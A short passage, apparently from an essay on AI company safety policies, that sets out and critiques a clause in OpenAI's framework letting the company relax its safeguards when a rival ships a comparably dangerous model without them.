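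The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This exception makes sense as a calculation of harm, because withholding a model protects people less once a similar one is available, but it is harder to defend as a rule about acceptable risk, since the people exposed didn't consent to the rival's model either.
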